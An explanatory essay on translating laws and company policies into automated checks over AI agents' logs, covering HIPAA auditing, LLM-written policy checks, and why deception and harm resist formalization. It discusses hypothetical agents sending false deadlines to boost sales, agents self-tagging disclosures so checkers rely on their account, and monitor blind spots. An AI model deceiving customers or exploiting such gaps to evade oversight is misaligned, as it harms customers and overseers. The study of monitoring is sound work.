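Even a rule that consists of a single number can be interpreted in different ways. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each worked alone with the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

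Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled the speed limit data by hand. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

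Much of the variation came from questions that a police officer with a speed gun rarely faces. Suppose a sensor takes one reading per second and a car stays 3 mph over the limit for three minutes. A program that treats every reading as an offence issues 180 tickets, one that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one, and one that tolerates up to 5 mph over the limit issues none. In the experiment, the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit, so there was a reasonable case for some tolerance.

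Violations in an agent's log can also be counted in more than one way. If the shop's agent mentions Ana's address in ten messages after erasing her data, a checker could report one violation or ten. The count matters if the company has to report it or if a penalty depends on it.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that perfect enforcement can change what a law does. They write that legislators wrote many laws assuming some leniency and discretion. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. They propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgment at another. A company could do this by having a program find possible violations and a person decide what to do about them.

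### Letting a language model translate

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and few lawyers can do it. Wiles formalizes a rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. The formula quantifies over people, times, ties and states of affairs, and Wiles doubts that any lawyer will ever write one like it. Alamdari and colleagues expect software to translate many rules from ordinary language into LTL.

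To test this idea, Wiles gave ChatGPT four English rules and asked it to write them as code in the formalism. He accepted all four translations, one after three attempts. While preparing the paper, he found that three of the four were wrong.

| Rule | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Anyone without a tie or with blond hair must leave the room | Ordered everybody out, including a woman who wore a tie and was not blond |
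| Every man must run | Gave the right output, but treated every name it received as a man's |
| If a manager has to do something, his secretary must write it down | Created the secretary's duty even when the person was not a manager |
| A satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the ground and ignored altitude |

The code for the satellite rule would report a distance of zero for a spacecraft 400 km directly above the station. All three faulty programs ran without an error message. For the rule about managers, ChatGPT wrote in a comment that one test should produce no duty, but the program printed a duty, and neither ChatGPT nor Wiles caught the mismatch.

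The study covers one session with a model from January 2024, and newer models translate better. But Wiles missed the errors because the code looked plausible, and more fluent models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Bhat and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to turn written policies into checks. They tested the checks on τ²-bench tasks in which an agent handles telephone customers' technical problems. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-30B, and received all the customer's information at the start.

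| Checks in use | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Checks from the written policy | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules learned from a few recorded runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus checks based on each request | 87.7% |

Most of the improvement came from requirements that the written policy lacked or stated incorrectly. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add "at most 2GB" of mobile data, but the tasks required exactly 2GB. A perfect translation would have accepted 1GB. The success rate is therefore a better measure of how well the checks fit the tasks than of how faithfully the model translated the policy.

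Vague policies caused the opposite problem. One policy prohibited agents from calling tools before they had the necessary information. The generated checks were based on a cautious reading of this rule, and Bhat and colleagues suspect that the checks blocked some legitimate calls.

#### What the Lean proofs cover

Bhat and colleagues also built a version with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model first writes a formal specification of each rule, then a program that checks the rule, and finally a proof that the program accepts and rejects exactly what the specification requires. People still have to compare the specification with the policy, but they no longer need to inspect the program. The agent succeeded in 83.8% of cases with these checks and in 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated by hand.

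The proof rules out a large class of programming errors. If the specification had been "more than 200 km in three-dimensional space", a program that measured distance along the ground would have failed the proof. The same faulty program would have passed if the model had put ground distance in the specification.

No proof can show that a formula matches a statute, because the proof would need an exact definition of both, and people can disagree about what a statute's words mean. Someone could prove that a monitor evaluates Governatori's four formulas correctly on every possible run, and the monitor would still pass the agent that illegally collected a blood test.

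### Tests that find bad translations

Nobody can prove that a translation is faithful, so translators have to look for evidence that it is wrong. A good way to start is to write short example traces, decide what the law requires in each, and only then run the formula on them. A test generator such as *MANTRA* could supply some of the examples.

The table tests the shop's two refund formulas. In each case, Ana cancels on 1 March, so the 14 days end on 15 March.

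| What happens next | Article 13 | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrives on 5 March, and the shop pays on 10 March | Complies, if nine days is not an undue delay | Satisfied |
| Ana sends neither the parcel nor proof of posting, and the shop doesn't pay | Complies | Satisfied |
| The same, but the shop had offered to collect the goods | Violation | Violated |
| The parcel arrives on 5 March, and on 10 March the shop refunds the goods but not standard delivery | Violation | Satisfied |
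| The parcel arrives on 15 March, and the shop pays on 16 March | Violation | Violated |
| The parcel arrives on 16 March, and the shop pays on 19 March | Depends on what counts as undue delay | Satisfied |

The fourth test shows that the formula wrongly accepts a partial refund, because the atom `refund(o)` has no amount. The last two tests show an oddity that is hard to see in either formula alone. The shop breaks the rule if it pays one day after a parcel arrives on 15 March, but it has three days to pay if the parcel arrives on 16 March. The shop might decide that Article 13 requires this, or shorten the period for late parcels.

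Tests are useful only if a wrong formula would fail them. The program that ordered everybody out of the room gave the expected answer in three of its four tests, because those three people had to leave. An engineer can find such weak tests by deliberately introducing an error into the formula, for example by deleting `collect_offer(o)`, and rerunning the tests. If every test still gives the same answer, none of them covers that part of the clause.

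#### Rules that never trigger

A formula of the form "if A, then B" passes every log if A can never be true. Governatori's first attempt at the repair duty had this fault. Its A required that nobody ever collects personal information and that somebody collects it now, which is a contradiction. A program can find impossible conditions like this before anyone deploys the rule.

Other conditions are possible but never occur in practice, such as the DAPRECO formula's requirement that consent be given at the exact moment of processing. Counting events in the log helps find these conditions. If 400 customers cancelled orders last month and the log contains no `collect_offer` event, either the agent never offered to collect anything or the labeler fails to label the offers.

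#### A second translation and a legal review

Another test is to have two people translate the clause separately and run both versions on the same logs. If the two versions give different results for a log, that points to a translation error or an ambiguity in the law. The speeding experiment suggests that the results could differ widely even for a simple rule.

The second translator has to start from the legal text, or both versions may share a mistake. Kahani and colleagues' three versions, for example, all ignored withdrawn consent. Palumbo and colleagues' coverage check for FORGE looks for a rule matching each written requirement, so it could reveal a missing clause without a second translation.

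Lawyers can review a translation without learning logic if they are asked about specific cases. Governatori showed legal professionals the Act and a scenario, not a formula, and got a clear answer. The shop's lawyer could likewise check the table of refunds and mark any verdict that looks wrong. If she hesitates over a case, the company should not leave that question to an engineer.

### Who chooses the reading

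A company that writes the predicates for its own agent also chooses how to read the law the agent must obey. In Besanson's example, the company, its lawyers and its purchasing managers set the 50,000-euro threshold above which a person must approve an order. The number depends partly on staffing, because a lower threshold sends more orders to approvers, and the system refuses orders that wait too long. A company that doesn't want to hire more approvers therefore has a reason to decide that "effective" oversight requires approval only for very large orders.

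Besanson recommends giving every predicate an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes. Lawyers, compliance staff, engineers and experts in the business should all approve each predicate. These records would show a regulator who adopted a reading of the clause and when, and would help the company find predicates that a later court decision had made obsolete. But they wouldn't stop the company from choosing the reading that suits it best. An auditor who only compares the log with the company's formulas would accept that choice without examining it.

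Programmers sometimes have to interpret a law because it is unclear. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Computers enforce the regulation automatically and must produce an answer for every possible situation, so programmers decide what is legal where the text doesn't. The paper argues that laws of this kind should be as precise as a mathematical text, and considers making the algorithm itself the official law. Nobody would then have to translate the law into code, but a programming error would bind every driver until someone changed the law.

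Regulators could take a smaller step by publishing test traces with the correct verdicts. Companies would still write their own predicates but would have to explain any official test their predicates failed. The CFPB's examples of debt-collection calls, which include dates, are already close to such a test set.

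## How much of a real statute a log can settle

A single clause can be unusually easy or hard to translate, so it is a poor guide to how much of a law a program could check. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates the 84 clauses on disclosing health information in the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and 15 clauses of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. With the legal text and explanations, the translation runs to about 120 pages.

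The 84 clauses cover only part of HIPAA. The full version, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), omits provisions that don't regulate particular actions. One requires US agencies to set "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records. Another makes a hospital non-compliant if it knew that an organisation it shares data with was repeatedly breaking their agreement. Any percentage for the 84 clauses therefore describes the part of the law that already most resembled rules about events.

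Of the 84 clauses, 58 are permissions, 7 are requirements and 19 are exceptions. One permission lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment by a health care provider. One requirement is that the patient authorise any disclosure of psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if at least one permission covers it and it meets every requirement:

`always, for all m: send(m) → (permission_1(m) or permission_2(m) or ...) and requirement_1(m) and requirement_2(m) and ...`

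The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act takes the opposite approach and allows every disclosure that no clause forbids.

Translation also exposed gaps in the laws. HIPAA lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to help control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues could not tell whether the authority may then use it for something else. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to a second outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Read literally, this clause binds only companies that received the data directly from a bank, so the second company can pass it to a third without breaking the rule. Even a complete log of all three transfers would not show a violation, because the clause does not cover the last one.

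### Objective and subjective atoms

Garg and colleagues call an atom objective if a program can decide it from logs, databases or calculation, and subjective if it needs a person's judgment. One HIPAA clause contains both kinds. It allows a hospital to give the police information about a dead patient to alert them to the death, if the hospital suspects that a crime caused it. A program can look up whether the recipient is a police officer, but a person has to judge whether the hospital suspects a crime.

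The 84 clauses contain 881 atoms, of which 303 are objective and 578 subjective. A program could therefore decide roughly a third of the atoms without changes at the hospital. Only one clause has no subjective atoms.

Those figures improve if the hospital does some design work first. Garg and colleagues estimate that this work would make 402 of the subjective atoms decidable. For example, a lawyer could approve the wording of a standard notice once, and a program would then only have to recognise the notice. The hospital could also give its information desk access only to the patient directory, so the purpose of every disclosure from that desk is known in advance. The table assumes the hospital has done this work.

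| Share of a clause's atoms that a program can decide | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 79% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

A program can still do at least half of the work in 29 of the 43 clauses in the last three rows. Five of the six clauses in the bottom row consist of a single subjective atom. The boundary between the first row and the rest matters more to an auditor, because 67 of the 84 clauses leave at least one question for a person. In the clause-by-clause figures, 35 of these leave exactly one question, and two clauses on patients' requests for their own records leave 11 each.

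DeYoung and colleagues also estimated how much audit work each clause would need per disclosure. They expected 17 clauses to need none, and another 30 to need only quick work by a trained person without expert knowledge, such as checking a disclosure's purpose. They expected the remaining 37 to need significant work by a medical or legal expert, because those clauses depend on matters such as professional judgment or compliance with another law.

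An AI agent could undo some of the design work by writing a new email for each patient, because the lawyer approved only the standard notice. The hospital could avoid this by making the agent fill in approved templates for disclosures.

An objective atom can also be wrong. Garg and colleagues assume that the sender tags each message with the patient's name and the type of information. The tag is objective because a program can read it, but they warn that it may not match the message. Whether the text actually contains that information is a subjective atom in their system. If an agent tags its own messages, the checker relies on the agent's account of what it disclosed. This problem affects every HIPAA clause that DeYoung and colleagues formalized, since they all depend on what a message contains.

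### From a partial log to a residual policy

Garg and colleagues' algorithm, `reduce`, takes a policy and an incomplete log and returns the residual policy. Suppose a hospital's agent sends a police officer message 212, which contains the file of a dead patient named Carl. The permission for suspicious deaths has six conditions, all of which must hold.

The policy covers infinitely many possible messages, so `reduce` looks only for those that the log shows the hospital sent. This requires every "for all" in a policy to come with a condition whose matches a program can list. A quick check of the policy confirms that it meets this requirement before the audit starts. In this example, `reduce` finds message 212.

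**Look up the atoms.** Each atom is true, false or unknown.

| Condition | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is a hospital | Staff and role records | True |
| The recipient is a police officer | Staff and role records | True |
| Carl has died | Patient record | True |
| The message carries health information | The message's tag | True |
| The purpose is to alert the police to the death | None | Unknown |
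| The hospital suspects that a crime caused the death | None | Unknown |

**Replace and simplify.** The algorithm writes "true" or "false" in place of each known atom and leaves the others alone. Simple rules then shorten the result. For example, "true and X" becomes X, and "false and X" becomes false. What remains of this permission is:

`alerts_police_to_death(212) and suspects_crime(hospital, Carl)`

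`reduce` also returns a copy of the policy that excludes message 212, so the next run will check new messages without rechecking that one.

If the recipient had been a journalist, the second condition would have been false, making the whole permission false regardless of what the hospital suspected. That alone would not prove a violation, because another permission might cover the disclosure. The full residual policy joins what is left of each permission with "or", so if any one permission reduces to "true", the others no longer need to be checked.

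#### Gaps that more records can fill

Some unknown atoms can be resolved by finding a missing record, without anyone's opinion. Garg and colleagues give a simplified policy that lets a hospital send a patient's health information only if the recipient is her doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if she consented earlier. In their example, the recipient is not her doctor, so the first condition fails regardless of the purpose, and the log contains no consent. If the log is complete up to the time of the audit, the algorithm reports a violation without asking anyone. If the log might have gaps, "the patient consented earlier" stays in the residual policy, because a consent form could still turn up.

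Conditions about future events, such as a reply due within 30 days, also stay in the residual policy. An auditor who receives a long residual policy should therefore first separate the questions that need judgment from those they can settle by checking another database or waiting.

#### What the algorithm guarantees

Garg and colleagues prove that `reduce` always finishes, and they prove two further properties:

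- **Correctness:** whatever information arrives later, the residual policy and the original policy get the same verdict.
- **Minimality:** the residual policy contains only atoms from the original policy that the log left unknown, so an auditor never has to answer a question that the log has already answered.

The correctness proof assumes that new information fills gaps and never changes a recorded value. If the hospital discovers that its role records were wrong, it must rerun the audit from the original policy. Minimality doesn't ensure that every remaining question affects the result. If a policy required that "the death was suspicious or it was not", `reduce` would still leave the atom in its output, although either answer would satisfy the policy.

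*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), a conference paper on the same algorithm, reports a test on simulated logs and finds `reduce` fast enough for practical use on HIPAA's disclosure clauses.

The algorithm can also run before an agent acts. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues suggest adding the proposed action to a copy of the log. The algorithm then allows the action, forbids it, or lists the conditions that someone must check first. A gateway could hold message 212 until a doctor confirmed the last two conditions in the table. But DeYoung and colleagues warn that requiring a person's decision at the moment of access could delay patient care, and they recommend that hospitals allow such access and audit it later.

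### Why the share of checkable atoms can mislead

After the design work, a program could decide 705 of the 881 atoms, or 80%. A few long clauses raise this figure, as six clauses contain 222 of the 402 atoms that the design work makes decidable. If every clause counts equally, the average share of decidable atoms is about 70%.

Atoms also differ in importance. A program can decide four of the six atoms in the clause on suspicious deaths, but not the one that requires suspicion. Without that atom, as DeYoung and colleagues point out, a hospital could give the police information about anyone who had died. Similarly, a program can decide three of the four atoms in the permission for treatment. The fourth is presumably the purpose, and without it a hospital could send a patient's records to her health care provider for any reason.

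Clauses also apply at different rates, and Garg and colleagues had no real data on those rates. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 disclosures a day, of which 900 rely on the permission for treatment. If each of those 900 leaves one question that a program can't settle, the program would finish only 10% of the cases, even if it could settle the other 100 completely. Conversely, a clause that needs a medical expert adds little work if it applies only twice a year.

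Violations may also be concentrated in the atoms a program can't decide. Datta and colleagues cite studies of hospital staff who opened the records of celebrities, relatives and neighbours out of curiosity, for money or for use in custody disputes. A nurse who looks up a neighbour may have the right role and open a type of record she uses every day, so that only her purpose is wrong. A program could decide most of the atoms for every access in the log and still find none of these violations.

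### Answering the questions that remain

A hospital can't afford to have a person review every access to patient records. Datta and colleagues describe an algorithm, Regret Minimizing Audits, for choosing which accesses to inspect. It groups accesses into types, such as access to celebrities' records and access to other patients' records. In each audit round, it chooses how many of each type to inspect within a budget. It keeps a weight for every possible choice and favours choices with higher weights. After the round, it raises the weights of choices that did better than expected and lowers the others. A violation costs the hospital more if an outsider discovers it later than if the audit catches it.

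The algorithm's regret is how much worse it does per round, on average, than the best fixed choice that an auditor could have made with full knowledge of the violations. This is at most about

2√(2 ln N / T)

where N is the number of possible choices and T the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the limit. The guarantee holds even if staff know the algorithm and adapt to it. It covers only the allocation of inspections, and a person still has to decide whether each inspected access was proper.

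Another approach is to replace a subjective atom with a record. Datta and colleagues propose rules under which a belief counts as justified if a suitable person has signed a statement supporting it. The hospital could require a doctor to sign a note of her suspicion before the agent sends Carl's file. A program can check that the note came before the disclosure. This would catch an agent that sent the file without a prior note, but not a doctor who signed without suspecting anything.

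### The GDPR and company policies

DAPRECO's totals of obligations, permissions and definitions in the GDPR show how many rules people have written as formulas. Unlike the HIPAA counts, they don't show how many of the atoms in those formulas a log could decide. A formula can contain a subjective atom such as `undue_delay(r)` as easily as `reply(r)`, so all 84 HIPAA clauses became formulas even though almost two thirds of their atoms were subjective.

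The GDPR's provisions also mix objective and subjective atoms. The date of a reply to Ana's erasure request is objective, while the need for an extension is subjective. The consent formulas contain no atom for whether she agreed freely. Omitting such an atom makes a formula fully checkable, but it then covers less of the law. A fair count for the GDPR would therefore have to start from the legal text and include the conditions the translators omitted.

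No comparable count appears to exist for the written policies of AI agents. The nearest figure comes from Kekatos and colleagues, who report that 29% of STAC attacks need a rule about the meaning of text, but this is a share of recorded attacks, not of policy clauses or an agent's ordinary work.

A company could produce a more useful figure from its own log by running every rule on a month of events and counting how many were settled automatically and how many left a question for a person. Suppose the shop's agent pays 100 refunds and sends 10,000 messages in a month. If approvals are numbered and records are complete, a program could settle the approval rule for every refund, but the honesty rule would leave a question for a person about each message. The program could fully check one of the two rules, yet it would settle only 100 of the 10,100 events.

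## Why deception and harm resist formalization

The shop's honesty rule bans deceptive messages, and the obvious message to check is event 6, in which the agent emailed Ana "offer ends tonight". The offer may have ended at midnight, or it may have run until the end of the month, with the correct date in a promotions calendar included in the agent's instructions. The shop's log contains neither the calendar nor the instructions, so the same eight events appear in both cases.

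A predicate over traces depends only on the trace, so it gives identical traces the same verdict. Under the honesty rule, the email is acceptable if the offer ended at midnight and probably a violation if the offer continued. The log is the same in both cases, so no predicate over it can return both verdicts, whatever language it is written in. The same limit applies to a language model that judges the log. Even if the model can estimate how often shops invent deadlines, it has no basis for treating the two cases differently.

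Only more information can separate the cases, and each addition settles part of the problem.

| Addition | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The offer's end date when the email went out | Whether the statement was true | Whether the agent had the date |
| Everything the model received before writing the email | Whether the agent had the date | Whether the date influenced the email |
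| Reruns of the agent with a different end date | Whether the email depends on the date | What Ana understood |
| Ana's later orders | Whether she bought the product | Whether she would have bought it anyway |

The same argument applies to logs that record more. Two agents may receive the same calendar and send the same email with a false deadline, one because its model overlooked the date and the other because a false deadline sells more. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish them, but a model can use a fact without writing it down.

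### What is missing

Conventional monitoring, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, assumes atoms that a program can observe and whose meaning is fixed. An atom such as "this message is deceptive" can fail that assumption in four ways:

- It depends on a fact outside the log, such as the end date. A company can often fix this by adding a record.
- It depends on what somebody believed or intended, like the hospital's suspicion of a crime in the HIPAA clause. For a language model, people also disagree about what would count as a belief.
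- It depends on what would otherwise have happened. No log contains the purchase that Ana would have made if the agent had never emailed her.
- It uses a word whose application is unsettled in unusual cases.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961) for the way a rule can be clear in ordinary cases but uncertain in others. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but people can disagree about an electric toy car. Whoever wrote the rule probably never thought of one, and more facts about the toy would not end the disagreement.

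Event 6 can raise the same problem. Suppose the offer ends at midnight and the shop starts an identical one at eight the next morning. Everyone may agree on the times, the agent's instructions and Ana's reaction, and still disagree about whether the offer "ended". The company can settle this in advance by defining "ended", but it then makes a choice the original rule left open.

### What legal definitions require

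The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has a general test for deception. In its policy statement on the subject, the FTC (1983) requires three things:

- a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- consumers who would be misled even though they act reasonably in the circumstances;
- information that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

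This test avoids some of the hardest inputs because the FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. Other areas of law can also hold a speaker liable without proof of intent. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements without anyone having to show that the chatbot meant to deceive.

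If the shop sold to US customers, a logged end date would therefore do much to decide event 6. The email makes an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material, so little would remain in dispute if the calendar showed that the offer continued.

Implied claims are harder to check. The FTC judges the overall impression of an advertisement, so accurate text may not repair a false headline. A checker therefore cannot clear a message by verifying each sentence separately. The FTC also takes the audience into account, judging an advertisement aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary member of that group.

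Literal falsehood is also a poor guide to deception. The FTC does not consider it deceptive to sell "Danish pastry" made in the United States, because hardly anyone thinks the name means the pastry was made in Denmark. But when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as obvious exaggeration, the FTC rejected the defence because the advertisement's other inflated claims would lead consumers to take the phrase more seriously. Both judgments depend on how consumers understand the words, and where the text does not settle that, the FTC may need outside evidence.

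#### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

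Event 6 would probably fall outside this ban even if the agent knew the deadline was false, since buying a coat a few days early is rarely a significant harm. In more serious cases, checking for a violation would require knowing what the person would otherwise have decided.

A company can estimate this for a group by sending the deadline to a random half of its customers and leaving it out for the rest. If 6% buy with the deadline and 4% buy without it, about a third of the buyers in the first group bought because of the deadline, assuming it put nobody off. The company can't tell from the experiment whether Ana was one of them.

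#### Same answer, different verdict

A recent US proposal would make a finding of deception depend on how a company designed its AI system. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published for comment in July, applies deception law to companies that market AI. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, it targets deliberate design choices that steer outputs away from what users reasonably expect, unless the company clearly discloses them. A hallucination, a false output that nobody designed, would not be a violation by itself.

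Two chatbots could therefore give the same false answer in identical conversations, and only one of the companies behind them would have a legal problem. The evidence distinguishing the two cases would be in training and design records.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it is vague and would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). The dispute is partly about open texture, since the meaning of "accurate" is clear for the date of a battle but much less clear for a summary of a political controversy.

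### Deception as a formula

Researchers have also defined deception mathematically. Ward and colleagues did so in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal games. A causal game is a diagram of which variables influence which others, together with the players' choices and payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into a program. A player S deceives a player T about a statement φ if:

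1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so applying it does not require access to mental states. A player believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed φ to be false. Roughly, a player intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

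One example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, then T decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

A weak S does best by defending, because T then believes that S is strong and does not attack. This gives S 2 points, whereas if S retreated, T would attack and S would get only 1. T's belief is false. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it had observed. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points, so S defends in order to prevent the attack. S's behavior therefore meets all three conditions for deception.

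The program gives the correct answer for any game small enough to check in every possible setting. Sahbane and colleagues used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both of their test games the agent learned the best honest policy. To apply the definition to event 6, with "the offer ends tonight" as φ, the shop would need to know:

- how Ana would act if she knew that the offer ended tonight, and if she knew that it continued;
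- what the agent would write if it had observed either end date;
- what the agent would write if Ana were certain to buy anyway;
- which honest policy to use for comparison.

The trace has none of this, because it records one message sent in one situation. Engineers could get the facts about the agent by rerunning it with a different calendar or an added line saying that Ana has already decided to buy, but they cannot get the facts about Ana this way. The games in the experiments also last a single step and keep T's policy fixed, while a real conversation has far too many possible settings to check one by one.

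### Harm as a comparison

Definitions of harm need a standard of comparison as well as a model of causes. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start with a causal model, a number for how good each outcome is for the person (its utility), and a default utility. An event harms her if:

- her actual outcome is worse than the default;
- the event, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

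Suppose Ana buys a coat because of the email. She pays 80 euros for a coat worth 120 euros to her, so she gains 40. Without the deadline, she would have compared shops and bought the same coat for 65, gaining 55. If the default is zero, meaning that a purchase should not leave her worse off than before, the email did not harm her. If the default is the 55 euros she would have gained without the deadline, the email did harm her, and *Quantifying Harm* (2022) would put the harm at 15 euros.

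Beckers and colleagues regard this dependence on the default as a strength. In their example, a diner leaves no tip. This harms the waiter if the default is that waiters receive tips, as in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects them. The causes, payoffs and payment log can be the same in both places.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can argue that hitting the fence was justified because Bob would otherwise have suffered a worse injury. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both obstacles. An agent's log usually omits the other actions the agent could have taken.

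Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the actual outcome with what would have followed a default action. With a for the action taken, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome and U for the person's utility, the harm is:

h = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a, x and y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The maximum ensures that only losses count.

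Their example uses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, while treatment 2 does this to 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered.

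The two treatments look the same in a log that records only treatment and survival, however many patients it covers. A trial against no treatment doesn't help either, since both treatments raise recovery from 50% to 80%. Recording whether each patient died of the disease or the treatment would reveal the difference, but not which of the dead would have recovered. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that any definition based only on what happened must give the wrong answer in some cases.

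The two definitions of harm can also disagree. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula compares the treatment with itself and gives a result of no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider that result plainly wrong, and their definition avoids it by using a default utility. A company checking for harm would have to choose a definition before collecting the inputs that definition requires.

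| Definition | Inputs that a trace of the agent's actions lacks |
|---|---|
| Deception, FTC | The truth of the claim, how reasonable consumers understand the whole message, and whether it affects their decisions |
| Manipulation, AI Act | The technique's aim or effect, the decision the person would otherwise have taken, and the likely harm |
| Deception, Ward and colleagues | The causal game, how both players would act on other information, and an honest policy for comparison |
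| Harm, Beckers and colleagues | The causal model, including the alternatives, the person's utilities and a default utility |
| Harm, Richens and colleagues | The causal model, the person's utilities and a default action |

Calculating whether harm occurred is the easier part. Beckers and colleagues show that this is intractable in general, but they expect practical models to be small enough for a program to check every possibility.

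### Replacing a standard with something checkable

Lawmakers face the same difficulty and often avoid it by substituting a test that is easier to apply. For example, a US rule presumes harassment after more than seven calls in seven days. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 includes a general ban on misleading practices, but it also lists specific practices that are always unfair. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, in order to rush the customer into a decision. Applying this entry doesn't require deciding whether a typical customer would be misled, though it still requires judging the seller's purpose.

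In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow explains when it is worthwhile to replace a standard with a rule. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they have the advantage when the same kind of conduct happens often, as with an agent that sends 10,000 messages a month.

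The shop could replace part of its honesty rule with two checks. First, the agent may state a deadline only by inserting the date from the promotions calendar into a template. Second, the shop may not restart an offer within a week of ending it. With p for the product and x for the price, the second check is:

`always, for all p, x: start_offer(p, x) → not once[0,7d] end_offer(p, x)`

A monitor can enforce both checks without anyone deciding what "deceptive" means. The checks would stop the false version of event 6 and the offer that restarts every morning. They would also block some honest conduct, such as restarting an offer because a delivery arrived late and customers had missed out. They would miss a false claim that the coat is waterproof.

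Imperfect checks can still be useful. If most misleading messages about offers involve deadlines, checking deadlines lets the shop remove most of them with little effort and leaves its staff more time for the rest. The general rules barely beat chance on R-Judge, where checks of actions had to replace judgments about text they were not written to address.

### A stand-in for truthful answers

Elkoussy and Perez tested a stand-in for whether an agent's answer has evidence behind it. Their grounding test requires every entity in the answer to appear in a tool result:

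`for all e in entities(answer): e in tool_results`

Agents answered ten questions about each of 16 public Python projects, asking where particular functions and classes were defined. The agents could list directories and open files. The entities were file paths, function names and other identifiers, and only files the agent had opened counted as evidence. Three models answered each question twice under an ordinary prompt and twice under a strict one, with instructions to use only what they had read or else reply that they didn't know. This produced 1,917 usable traces.

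Another language model read each trace and judged whether the evidence supported every claim in the answer. The judge and the grounding test agreed on 77.6% of traces, mostly because both rejected most answers. The test passed 20.9% and the judge passed 6.4%, and two unrelated checks with those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

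Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for accepting an answer. Their totals contradict the claim that it was necessary. If every answer the judge accepted had also passed the test, the two would have agreed on about 85.5% of traces. The actual agreement rate implies that only about four in ten of the accepted answers passed. One likely reason is that the judge could count a file name in a directory listing as evidence, while the test could not.

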